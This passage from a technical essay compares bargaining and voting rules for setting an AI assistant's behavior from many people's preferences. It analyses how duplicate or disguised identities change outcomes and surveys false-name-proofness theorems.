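A good compromise therefore protects against small attacks, and beyond that point the usual difference between the two rules returns.

When an option is behind, a closer vote makes copying more effective under the sum but less effective under the product. Suppose ten people divide between A and B, and one of those who want B makes copies. Under the sum, B takes everything once its entries outnumber A's, so a closer vote requires fewer copies. Under the product, if a people want A, one copy raises the probability of B from (10 − a)/10 to (11 − a)/11. This increase of a/110 is smaller when fewer people want A.

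| People for A and for B | Sum: copies needed for B to take everything | Product: increase in B's probability from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 0.082 |
| 7 and 3 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 6 and 4 | 3 | 0.055 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 0.045 |

The sum is easiest to manipulate when opinion is evenly divided. Under the product, a person gains most from a first copy when the fewest others share their preference. The difference between the two rules grows with the number of people. If 501 people want A and 499 want B, adding three copies of a B supporter switches the decision entirely from A to B under the sum, but only raises the probability of B from 0.499 to 0.5005 under the product.

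The product is not always harder to manipulate than the sum, as a small example from Brandl and colleagues shows. One person values behavior A at 1 and behavior B at 0, and the other values A at 1 and B at 3. If q is the probability of A, the product without copies is q(3 − 2q), which peaks at q = 0.75. One copy of the first person changes it to q²(3 − 2q), which peaks at q = 1. The sum is 3 + (k − 2)q, where k counts the first person and their copies. It is therefore largest at B with no copies, A and B tie with one copy, and it is largest at A with two. Maximin selects A without any copies, since the smaller of q and 3 − 2q is largest at q = 1.

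These results for the sum and maximin also depend on the scale of the reports. If the second person's utilities are divided by three, so that B is worth 1 to them, the sum selects A with certainty even without copies, and maximin gives A a probability of 0.6. The product still gives A a probability of 0.75 before copying and 1 after one copy.

Ordinary RLHF does not match any one of the three rules, because its reward model learns from comparisons and not from utilities. Halpern and colleagues set out the formulas for an idealized version, which we can apply to the medication example. Suppose each of the k + 9 entries supplies one comparison of A with B. The fitted reward for B then exceeds the reward for A by log(k/9). Fine-tuning multiplies the model's original odds of B by e raised to β times this gap, where β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. If the model originally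 chose A and B equally often, the result is

p/(1 − p) = (k/9)^β

With β = 1, the tenth person gets k/(k + 9), the same as under the product. As β grows, the result approaches that of the sum rule, which jumps at nine identities. Halpern and colleagues also report that many prominent deployments first reduce conflicting labels to a majority vote. The majority vote brings the jump back, because the tenth person's ninth copy would switch the recorded preference from A to B.

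### A disagreement point that moves with the copies

These figures assume disagreement utilities that do not depend on the list. The figures change if the fallback is to do whatever a randomly drawn identity prefers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this fallback the random dictator point and include it among several reasonably natural disagreement points. In their setting, the chance of drawing each theory is the person's degree of belief in it.

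On the quarter circle with k = 2, the copier's favorite comes up with probability 2/3, so the disagreement utilities are 2/3 for the copier and 1/3 for the other person. The product is now (u₁ − 2/3)² × (u₂ − 1/3), and setting its derivative along the curve to zero gives

2u₂(u₂ − 1/3) = u₁(u₁ − 2/3)

The solution is u₁ ≈ 0.864 and u₂ ≈ 0.503. With disagreement fixed at zero, the copier would have had 0.816.

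We can separate the two effects of the copy by changing the weight and the fallback one at a time:

| Disagreement utilities (copier, other person) | Copier's utility with weight 1 | Copier's utility with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0, 0) | 0.707 | 0.816 |
| Fixed at (1/2, 1/2), an even draw | 0.707 | 0.759 |
| Moved by the copy to (2/3, 1/3) | 0.825 | 0.864 |

If a developer calculates the random draw over real people, the middle row applies, and the copy raises the copier's utility by 0.05. If the draw is over identities, the same copy raises it by 0.16, mostly because the copier's fallback improves. The copier gets 0.950 with four identities (0.894 with disagreement at zero) and 0.987 with nine (0.949), which is close to the 0.994 they would get under the sum.

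Maximin is no longer immune to copying if the developer applies it to gains over this fallback instead of to utilities. At k = 2, it equalizes the gains, so u₁ − 2/3 = u₂ − 1/3 and the copier gets 0.854. The sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so the copier still gets 0.894 under it.

The moving fallback gives copies no extra gain in the medication example. A random draw from the list selects B with probability k/(k + 9), the same probability that the product gives with disagreement at zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the two match for two parties and two options when disagreement gives each party its worst available utility. The random draw is already efficient, so no agreement could improve on it for both sides.

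In the same example, copies gain nothing if the fallback is fixed and efficient. If the fallback is a coin toss between A and B, the probability of B stays at 0.5 for every k.

If a developer's fallback is to keep the previous version of the system running, deleting the copies is not enough to undo the attack. The developer must also reset the disagreement point. Suppose the tenth person enters the first round with nine identities and the disagreement point is zero, which gives B a probability of 0.5. The developer then finds the eight copies, deletes them and bargains again, with the current version as the disagreement point. Any move back toward 0.1 would put the tenth person below their disagreement utility, so the Nash solution stays at 0.5.

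## The view that copies should have no effect, and the impossibility results

One response to these gains is to demand a rule under which copies give no advantage. The argument starts from open systems, where anyone with another e-mail address can register again and nobody can check who is behind a name. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, concede that technical barriers can stop one person from acquiring an enormous number of names. That may be enough against a spammer, but someone who wants to sway a collective decision can benefit from just two or three. Conitzer and Yokoo therefore accept that people can enter several times and look for rules under which entering once is always the best choice.

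A rule is false-name-proof if no participant ever gains by adding copies. A developer with such a rule would not need to find duplicates, because nobody would have a reason to create them.

### From auctions to votes

The concept comes from research on internet auctions. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002; journal version 2004) examines auctions that sell several items at once. In the standard design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the items go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. A bidder using only one name can't do better than bidding honestly.

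A bidder can gain by using a second name, as an example from Conitzer and Yokoo shows. One bidder offers $100 for a pair of items, and a rival values the pair at $80. If the rival bids honestly, they lose. If they enter as two people who each bid $80 for one of the items, they win both and pay $20 for each. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both prevent bidders from gaining through false names and always give the items to the people who value them most.

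The rival's two identities bid on different items, so neither is a copy of the other. Work that grew out of auctions therefore uses a broader condition called strong false-name-proofness, under which no participant gains by adding identities, whatever preferences those identities have. Many papers omit the word "strong".

Votes are easier to manipulate with false names than auctions are. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, point out that a false bidder may have to pay for unwanted items, while an extra vote carries little risk. Under majority rule, one person who wants A can beat two people who want B by adding two names. Organizers still hold elections in which people can vote repeatedly, although Conitzer and Yokoo admit that this sounds like a bad idea from the start. Their example is the online vote for the "New Seven Wonders of the World",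 which asked voters only for an e-mail address.

The theorems below assume that extra names are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) identifies the same assumption in earlier work.

### Why a copy must change nothing

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study the weaker condition, which covers only copies. They consider copying the simplest manipulation, since it takes no more thought than reloading a webpage and clicking the same option again. They combine the condition with participation, which requires that no one is ever worse off submitting their preferences than staying out.

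Suppose that each person ranks the outcomes without ties and that the rule selects a single outcome. Compare a list of people with the same list plus one copy of someone already on it.

1. By false-name-proofness, the person likes the outcome without the copy at least as much as the outcome with it.
2. By participation, anyone with the copy's preferences likes the outcome with the copy at least as much as the outcome without it.

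The copy has the same preferences as the person, so the person likes the two outcomes equally. The person's ranking has no ties, so the two outcomes must be the same.

Such a rule can depend on which rankings appear on the list but not on how often each one appears. Adding a person who agrees with someone already on the list therefore changes nothing, because their ranking is the same as a copy's. In the medication example, nine supporters of A have no more influence than one.

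Bonifacio and Fioravanti derive two further results from this. The first is anonymity, which means that the outcome does not depend on which name a ranking comes from. To move a ranking from one name to another, we can add a copy under the new name and then delete the original, and neither step changes the outcome. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a rule that follows one named person whenever that person is on the list, and otherwise keeps the status quo, satisfies participation but is not anonymous.

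The other result is that no such rule can be neutral, that is, treat all behaviors alike. Suppose one person wants A and another wants B. If we swap the labels A and B, a neutral rule must switch its choice. But the relabeled list still has one person for each behavior, so an anonymous rule must keep its choice. A rule that selects a single behavior cannot do both. A false-name-proof rule therefore has to settle the nine-to-one dispute by a built-in bias toward A or B.

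### Choosing a set of features

When people decide which features an assistant should have, such as citing sources or adding warnings, the outcome is a set of features. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider a weaker kind of neutrality for this case, which requires only that relabeling the features relabels the chosen set in the same way. They add two conditions: for any number of people, every set wins on some list, and the rule depends only on each person's favorite set. They prove that if people may rank the sets in any way, no rule satisfies these three conditions together with false-name-proofness and participation.

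The proof works by shrinking the list. Someone whose favorite set contains some but not all of the features must be able to change the outcome by joining. Otherwise one-person lists could produce at most three outcomes, while even two features allow four sets. Since the rule depends only on favorites, we can move the set that wins without this person to second place in their ranking without affecting the outcome. By participation, the set that wins with them must be at least as good for them as that second choice, and since it is a different set, it must be their favorite.

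We then remove everyone else, one at a time. People with the same favorite count as copies, so removing them changes nothing. Before removing someone who isn't a copy, we rearrange their ranking so that the current outcome comes last. If removing them changed the outcome, they would have done better to stay out, which participation forbids. So the person we started with gets their favorite set even when they are alone on the list. Relabeling the features shows that the same is true of anyone whose favorite set has the same number of features.

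Finally, no set can win when the list has two such people with different favorite sets. If some third set won, we could remove one person in the same way, and the other would be left alone on the list with a set that is not their favorite. If one person's favorite won, we could relabel the features so that the two favorites trade places. The list would look the same, but the other person's favorite would have to win.

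The theorem no longer holds if preferences are separable, meaning that adding a feature the person likes on its own improves every set, and adding any other feature worsens every set. Someone who likes long explanations and likes warnings, but can't stand the two together, does not have separable preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report an earlier result for separable preferences. A rule is false-name-proof, gives nobody a reason to lie and allows every set to win exactly when each feature needs either a single vote or a unanimous vote to be included.

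If a referral to a pharmacist is one of the features, the tenth person can therefore either impose it on the other nine or never get it, depending on the threshold. One vote is enough to impose a feature under one threshold and to veto it under the other, so additional votes have no value.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also construct a less extreme rule, which includes a feature if it appears in more than half of the distinct favorite sets on the list. Copies are useless because they add no new set. But suppose nine people want no features and one person wants only warnings. Warnings appear in one of the two distinct sets, so the rule leaves them out. If the tenth person adds an identity that wants warnings and sources, warnings appear in two of three distinct sets and sources in one. The rule now includes only warnings, as the tenth person wanted. The rule is therefore false-name-proof but not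 strongly false-name-proof, and the added identity's answers differ from the tenth person's own on only one feature.

### Rules that use chance

A rule that selects a single behavior needs a built-in preference to break the tie between A and B, but a lottery does not. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked which neutral rules satisfy both strong false-name-proofness and participation when people submit rankings and the rule may use chance. The answer is a single family, whose members differ only in a number q between 0 and 1:

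- With probability q, the rule picks a behavior uniformly at random.
- With probability 1 − q, it draws two behaviors at random. If everyone on the list prefers the same one, it picks that one. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin between them.

The medication example has only two behaviors, so the draw always produces A and B. Nine people prefer A and one prefers B, so the rule tosses a coin. The other branch also gives each behavior a probability of 0.5, so the probability of B is 0.5 for every q. It would still be 0.5 with a million people on one side.

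Conitzer and Yokoo check case by case that extra identities are useless. For someone who wants B, there are three cases. If the other entries already include both behaviors, this person can't change the outcome. If all the others want A, one entry for B forces the coin toss, and further entries add nothing. If all the others want B, an honest entry keeps the list unanimous.

With two behaviors, even the weaker condition forces the coin toss. A person who prefers B cares only about B's probability, so by the same two steps as before, a copy cannot change it. Nine people against one must then give the same result as one against one, where a neutral rule has to give each behavior equal probability.

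| People for A and for B | Probability of B: Nash product | Probability of B: Conitzer's rule with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 1 |

With more behaviors, these rules perform poorly even when everyone agrees. If there are m behaviors and all ten people have the same favorite, that behavior wins only when it is one of the two drawn. At q = 0, this happens with probability 2/m, which is 0.67 for three behaviors and 0.2 for ten.

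The rules also fail to select good compromises. Suppose the assistant could also do C, which is to answer directly and suggest that a pharmacist confirm the dose. All ten people value C at 0.7. The nine rank the behaviors A, C, B and the tenth ranks them B, C, A, so they disagree about every pair. The rules then give each behavior a probability of 1/3. This gives everyone an expected utility of 0.57, so all ten would prefer that the assistant always do C.

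Strong false-name-proofness is much more restrictive than requiring that nobody gain by lying about their preferences. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that lottery rules under which nobody gains by misreporting a ranking are random mixtures of rules that only one person can affect and rules that always choose between the same two alternatives. As Conitzer and Yokoo note, these include drawing a person at random and choosing their favorite. In the medication example, that method gives B a probability of 0.1, the same as the Nash product. But each extra name gives a person another chance of being drawn, so the method is not false-name-proof.

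### Lies, newcomers and a fixed default

Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, relates strong false-name-proofness to three older conditions for rules that select a single outcome. A rule is strongly false-name-proof if it is anonymous, strategy-proof (nobody gains by misreporting) and population monotonic (newcomers never make anyone already on the list better off). When rankings have no ties, every strongly false-name-proof rule also has all three properties.

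Strong false-name-proofness implies population monotonicity because the outcome depends only on the list of entries, not on who submitted them. If a participant cannot gain by adding some set of entries, they also cannot gain when other people submit the same entries, even if those people are allies.

If the rule also satisfies participation, no one gains by submitting a false entry instead of an honest one. Strong false-name-proofness implies that submitting only the honest entry is at least as good as submitting both, and participation implies that submitting both is at least as good as submitting only the false one.

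A classic theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that if three or more outcomes can win and nobody can gain by lying, one person must be a dictator. Anonymity rules out a dictator when there are two or more people. Bonifacio and Fioravanti infer that only constant rules remain. This is slightly too strong, because some rules with two possible outcomes also remain, such as choosing A unless everyone prefers B to A.

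Restricting people's preferences makes more rules possible. Todo and colleagues study single-peaked preferences, where the outcomes lie on a line and each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their favorite point. The median of the favorites is a popular choice because nobody can gain by misreporting their favorite, but copies can move it. If three people's favorites are 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and the first person can lower it to 1 by adding two copies of themselves.

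Todo and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule that is efficient, anonymous and strongly false-name-proof uses a point α that the designer sets in advance. If α lies between the lowest and highest favorites, the outcome is α. If all the favorites are on one side of α, the outcome is the favorite closest to α. Equivalently, with n people, the outcome is the median of their n favorites and n − 1 extra votes for α.

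In the medication example, we can treat the probability of B as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The nine people's favorite point is 0 and the tenth person's is 1, so the outcome is α. If the developer sets α = 0.1, the result is the same as the Nash product gives with no copies, and copies cannot change it. But the probability of B would also be 0.1 if nine people wanted B and one wanted A, because the developer's default settles every disagreement between the two sides, regardless of how many people are on each.

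Conitzer and Yokoo doubted that restricting preferences would help, because the coin toss is already the best available rule with two alternatives. The rules with a fixed α avoid that result because they are not neutral. Todo and colleagues also show that a randomized rule for the line, proposed earlier by Procaccia and Tennenholtz, is strongly false-name-proof and does not need a default. It picks among the lowest favorite, the highest favorite and the point halfway between them, so people whose favorites lie between those extremes have no influence.

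### Lotteries with cardinal utilities

Nash bargaining takes numerical utilities as input and can return a lottery. Bonifacio and Fioravanti's theorems, Bu's result, and Todo and colleagues' characterization of the rules with a fixed α all cover rules that select a single outcome from people's rankings. Conitzer's result covers rules that can return lotteries, but those rules also take rankings as input. None of these theorems applies directly to rules that use utilities, although some of the arguments behind them do.

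The two-step argument about copies carries over in a weaker form. False-name-proofness and participation still imply that a copy leaves its owner's utility unchanged. With two behaviors, the lottery must then also stay the same, unless the owner is indifferent between them. With three or more, different lotteries can give the owner the same utility, so a copy could still make other people better or worse off.

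Some rules satisfy both conditions in this setting. Maximin, for example, ignores copies, and it satisfies participation at least when there are no ties. If the newcomer would be worse off than everyone else under the old outcome, the new outcome must give the newcomer at least as much, because otherwise the minimum would be lower than under the old outcome. If someone else is worse off than the newcomer, the old outcome is still the best one.

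However, maximin is not strongly false-name-proof. With behavior C available, it selects C with certainty, and all ten people get a utility of 0.7. Suppose the tenth person adds an identity that values B at 1, C at 0.4 and A at 0. This identity would get only 0.4 from C, so maximin now selects B with probability 0.23 and C with probability 0.77. The tenth person's true utility rises to 0.77, and the other nine people's utility falls to 0.54.

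No efficient rule can avoid this problem when there are three or more behaviors. The argument that lying doesn't help uses only comparisons between outcomes, so it also applies to lotteries and utilities. Brandl and colleagues report a 1980 theorem by Hylland that every efficient rule of this kind can be manipulated by misreporting utilities unless it is a dictatorship. A rule that treats all names alike cannot be a dictatorship, so if it satisfies participation and is strongly false-name-proof, it must be inefficient.

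### The conflict with proportional guarantees

The weaker condition, which covers only exact copies, is compatible with efficiency but conflicts with proportionality. A rule is proportional if a group that agrees on a favorite gets a share of the decision at least as large as its share of the identities. The Nash product meets this requirement in the medication example.

Suppose one person wants only A and another wants only B. Each makes up half of the list, so a rule with a proportional guarantee must give each behavior a probability of at least 1/2, and therefore exactly 1/2. Now suppose the person who wants B enters under k identities. These identities make up k/(k + 1) of the list, so the probability of B must be at least k/(k + 1). This is more than 1/2 for every k above 1, so the person gains by using copies and the rule is not false-name-proof.

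The proof relies only on the fact that the rule receives the same input from nine people as from one person using nine names. It does not use participation, neutrality or efficiency, and it covers lotteries whether people report rankings or utilities. For example, a list might have one entry for A and nine for B. A proportional rule must give B nine tenths of the decision if the nine entries come from different people, while a false-name-proof rule must give B at most one half if they all come from one person. The list is the same in both cases, so no rule can be both proportional and false-name-proof.

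The same reasoning gives the exact size of the gain in any two-sided dispute. If nine people want A and the tenth wants B and has k identities, the guarantee requires at least 9/(k + 9) for A and at least k/(k + 9) for B. These minimums add up to 1, so each side gets exactly its minimum. Replacing the Nash product with any other rule that has a proportional guarantee would therefore leave the reward for copies unchanged in this example.

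A developer might settle for guaranteeing each group at least a fixed fraction c of its proportional share. Suppose m people each have a different favorite and value everything else at zero. Any one of them could add copies of themselves until the copies made up nearly the whole list, and their favorite would then get a probability of nearly c or more. If the rule is false-name-proof, the copies cannot have helped, so the favorite must already have had a probability of at least c without them. This holds for all m favorites, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so c can be at most 1/m. A false-name-proof rule can therefore guarantee a group at most half of its proportional share when there are two favorites, and at most a tenth when there are ten.

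Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2002 that the Nash product is the only rule with a proportional guarantee among those that apply a fixed function f to each person's utility and maximize the total. When f is smooth, we can see why by dividing the list into three or more groups that each like a different behavior. The guarantee requires the probability p of each group's behavior to equal the group's share of the list. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one behavior to another cannot change the total, so p × f′(p) must be the same for every group. We can choose the groups' sizes freely, so p × f′(p) must be constant. This makes f a logarithm, up to a constant factor and an added constant, so the rule is the Nash product.

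Giving up proportionality would not be enough to make copies worthless. The Nash product rewards every extra copy because it satisfies strict participation. This property means that, when people simply like or dislike each behavior, anyone who would get less than full utility by staying out gains by taking part. Brandl and colleagues note that a large class of rules that maximize a sum of transformed utilities also has this property, so they reward copies too.

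This incentive is harmless for the donors that Brandl and colleagues study because the exponent on each donor's utility is the amount they contributed. A donor who splits $100 between two names gets two factors with exponent 50, whose product equals the single factor with exponent 100. To gain influence, the donor has to contribute more money. In a survey that gives each new name an exponent of 1, a respondent can gain influence just by adding names.

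## The view that a different bargaining rule removes the problem

A developer who wants to settle AI behavior by bargaining doesn't have to use the Nash product. If another bargaining rule ignores duplicates, switching to it looks easier than searching for them. According to the published review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, Kalai saw that splitting one's interests between several agents gains nothing under a rule that gives each player a payoff proportional to the most that player could get. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived this rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for two people from four axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

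### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

Let bᵢ be the highest utility that party i gets in any feasible outcome, however badly the others do there. In a given outcome, party i gets this fraction of its best possible gain:

fᵢ = (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the outcome at which all these fractions are equal and as large as possible. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions another common description, that the rule minimizes each player's relative concession.

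In the medication example, everyone's best utility is 1 and the disagreement point is 0, so the fractions equal the utilities. The direct answer (A) and the referral (B) each get a probability of 0.5, as under maximin. The two rules differ when people use different scales. Multiplying the tenth person's utilities by ten lowers the probability of B under maximin but not under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it also multiplies that person's best utility by ten.

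The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps Nash's scale axiom but drops independence of irrelevant alternatives. For two-person problems, it instead satisfies a monotonicity condition, under which adding options cannot make either person worse off if each person's best possible utility stays the same.

The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose one person wants only A, another wants only B, and both value a compromise at 0.75. Both rules choose the compromise. The developer then finds a new behavior that is worth 1 to the first person and 0.7 to the second. The Nash solution switches to it entirely, so the second person drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes it with B in a ratio of ten to three, and both people get 0.77. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly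 to one player's bargaining advantage.

### Why copies have no effect, and two conditions

A copy has the same utility, disagreement utility and best possible utility as its owner, so it has the same fraction in every outcome. Adding it to the list doesn't change the set of outcomes with equal fractions or the best outcome in that set, so copies gain nothing, as under maximin.

This argument assumes that the copies do not change the disagreement point. If the fallback is to follow a randomly drawn identity, a copy improves its owner's fallback under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution too. For the two people on the quarter circle, one copy raises its owner's utility from 0.707 to 0.8.

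The other condition concerns efficiency. With three or more parties, equalizing the fractions can waste utility. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which three people each get 1/2 even though another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. This can happen if one person wants A, another wants B and a third likes both equally. Every mixture of A and B fully satisfies the third person, so equalizing the fractions means making that person worse off for no one's benefit. The paper also cites a proof that no rule for three or more parties can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic.

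The usual repair is to maximize the smallest fraction first, then the next smallest, and so on. Copies still have no effect if the developer can mix behaviors freely, because a copy's fraction rises whenever its owner's does. But copies matter again if the developer has to choose either A or B. Either choice leaves somebody with nothing, so the smallest fraction is always zero, and the rule then selects the behavior that leaves fewer identities with nothing. This amounts to a majority vote among identities, so if nine identities favor A, the tenth person can get B chosen by having ten.

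### Identities that divide a payoff

Thomson replied to Kalai's observation in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986). In Kalai's version of replication, every agent of a player enjoys the player's whole payoff. Thomson considered this too restrictive and, according to the review, suited only to state-controlled economies. In the version he found more natural, a player's agents can divide the player's payoff among themselves however they like, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is no longer immune to replication.

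When two people are dividing a sum of money, one of them can send k agents to bargain in their place, each of whom would keep the entire sum in the best case. All k + 1 parties then have the same best possible gain, so each gets 1/(k + 1) of the money. The agents pass their shares to the person who sent them, who ends up with k/(k + 1) instead of half.

The same calculation works for other frontiers. If each of the first person's k agents gets a fraction t of that person's best gain, together they get kt, while the second person gets a fraction t of their own best gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution thus gives the first person k times as large a fraction as the second. Under the Nash product, k agents who split a gain x equally contribute (x/k)^k, which is x^k times a constant, so the first person has weight k whether each agent gets the full gain or they divide it.

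On the quarter circle, with disagreement fixed at zero, the first person gets:

| Identities of the first person | Nash product, payoff shared or divided | Kalai–Smorodinsky, payoff shared | Kalai–Smorodinsky, payoff divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.970 |
| 9 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.994 |

When identities divide a payoff, the attacker gains more under the rule that was supposed to stop the attack than under the Nash product. The numbers in the last column are the same as those for copies under the sum rule.

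*Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) later extended two concepts of replication, "conflictual" and "non-conflictual", from bargaining to a wider class of games. The names suggest the same distinction between identities that have a payoff in common, and so have nothing to disagree about, and identities that divide a payoff, and so compete with each other.

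A shared AI policy fits Kalai's version because the assistant follows the same policy for every account. Thomson's version would apply directly if accounts bargained over something they use up separately, such as an allowance of free queries. But people can also divide the payoff from a shared policy by giving their identities different preferences.

### Identities that claim different preferences

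Suppose the tenth person objects only to the direct answer and would be equally happy if the assistant referred the user to a pharmacist, a doctor or the package leaflet. Their honest entry gives each referral a utility of 1 and the direct answer 0. The other nine people value only the direct answer. If everyone's entry is honest, maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution give the referrals a total probability of 0.5, the Nash product gives them 0.1 and the sum gives them 0.

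The tenth person now replaces the honest entry with k identities, each of which claims to want only one particular kind of referral. If a is the probability of a direct answer and p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k referrals, the rules respond as follows:

- Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution make all k + 1 probabilities equal, so each is 1/(k + 1). The referrals together get k/(k + 1).
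- The Nash product maximizes a⁹ × p₁ × … × pₖ. Each behavior's probability is then its share of the k + 9 entries, so the referrals together get k/(k + 9).
- The sum rule maximizes 9a + p₁ + … + pₖ. The direct answer has nine supporters and each referral has one, so the referrals get nothing.

With three identities, the tenth person gets 0.75 under maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 0.25 under maximizing the product of utilities, and 0 under maximizing their sum. This is another form of Thomson's divided payoff, because each identity's claimed utility is the probability of its own referral, while the tenth person's true utility is the total of those probabilities.

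Exact copies of the honest entry would have given different results:

| Identities of the tenth person | Product: copies or different claims | Sum: copies | Sum: different claims | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky: copies | Maximin and Kalai–Smorodinsky: different claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

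The sum rewards identities that agree, while maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reward identities that appear to disagree. The latter two rules are therefore false-name-proof here but not strongly false-name-proof. The product responds equally to both kinds of identities in this example.

The tenth person can gain from the attack under maximin without being exactly indifferent between the referrals, as long as they value the others more than half as much as their favorite. Suppose the pharmacist is worth 1 to them and every other referral is worth v. With k identities making different claims, their utility is (1 + (k − 1)v)/(k + 1). For every k of two or more, this is greater than the 1/2 they get by being honest whenever v is above 1/2.

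A developer could merge the three referrals into one behavior, which would make the k identities exact copies that gain nothing. This is feasible when the list of behaviors is short and the developer knows which differences people care about. It is harder when people judge free-form answers, since almost any answer has variants that one person finds interchangeable and another does not. Merging the pharmacist with the leaflet would also hurt someone who wants only one of them.

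Looking for repeated entries would not expose the attack either, because no two entries match. Three honest people who each wanted a different kind of referral would together submit the same list.

Several people can coordinate to carry out the attack without extra accounts. Suppose the nine people who want a direct answer don't care how the assistant words it. If each claims to want only one specific wording, and each picks a different one, maximin gives each wording 0.1, and the direct answer's total rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tenth person then responds with k identities, the direct answer gets 9/(k + 9). Once both sides exaggerate their internal differences as much as they can, the outcome is the same as the Nash product would have given, but the developer no longer knows people's true preferences.

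### A rule that cannot count people

Ignoring copies has a drawback even if everyone is honest. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between distant parties who cannot communicate, illustrates this with three people dividing one unit of extra utility. Two of them have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to their shared goal and half to the third person. If all three had different goals, each goal would get a third, so the first two people's goals would get two thirds in total. The two people therefore lose influence by sharing a goal. The Nash product gives their shared goal two thirds, which the study cites as a reason to prefer the Nash product.

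Mistakes also do more damage. Suppose 999 people want A and one person ticks B because they misread the question. Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution give B half of the decision, while the Nash product gives it a thousandth. An outsider who wants to cause trouble can do the same with a single account. Although these rules give no extra weight to a second identical entry, they give a great deal to the first entry for any new position.

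A developer might look for a rule that counts people to some extent. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution apparently has no generalization with an adjustable trade-off between equity and efficiency. But *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a power α ≥ 0. Size has no effect when α = 0, and a group of nine has nine times the power of one person when α = 1.

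We can apply this idea to a list of entries by treating identical entries as a group and using the group's bargaining power as its exponent in the Nash product. The nine people then have an exponent of 9^α. If the tenth person makes k copies of an honest entry (counting the original), their exponent is k^α, and the referrals get k^α/(k^α + 9^α). If the identities make different claims, they form k groups of one, and the referrals get k/(k + 9^α). For three identities, this gives:

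| α | One honest entry | Three identical identities | Three identities with different claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Setting α to 0 has the same effect as deleting duplicate entries before multiplying, and in this example it gives the same results as maximin. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of copies, but they give a lone dissenter more power and make it more advantageous to disguise copies as different people. At α = 1, which is the ordinary Nash product, disguising copies makes no difference. Values above 1 protect the majority by leaving a real minority with very little.

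Defenders of maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that these rules are meant to protect small minorities, in line with Chakraborty and colleagues' case for maximin. The corresponding argument in bargaining theory is that two players who could each reach a payoff of 1 deserve equal shares. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites some experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people in real-life settings prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's.

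*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects this idea of fairness, arguing that splitting gains equally makes sense only if the parties have a common currency, such as money that is worth the same to each of them. Someone who accepts equal shares between two players must still decide whether nine people who agree count as one player or nine.

The defense is most persuasive when the developer has chosen the parties in advance. A developer could, for example, name patients, pharmacists and doctors as three groups and decide that none should lose out because it is small. Extra accounts would then gain nothing unless they could create a fourth group or change what an existing group appears to want. But if the list of parties is open, anyone can create a new minority by submitting a set of preferences that nobody else has submitted, and maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution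 will protect it as if it were real.

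## The view that weights should be fixed before bargaining

Another response keeps the Nash product but changes where the weights come from. On this view, the product should respond to weight, because nine people who agree should count for more than one person. But the developer should decide how much each participant counts before anyone submits preferences, instead of letting the number of names set the weight. A participant who then opens more accounts has to divide the same weight among them.

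### Dividing a fixed weight

Suppose participant 1 has a total weight of w and divides it among k identities, so that w₁ + … + wₖ = w. Copies have the same gain as their owner, so their factors in the Nash product multiply to

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × … × (u₁ − d₁)^wₖ = (u₁ − d₁)^w

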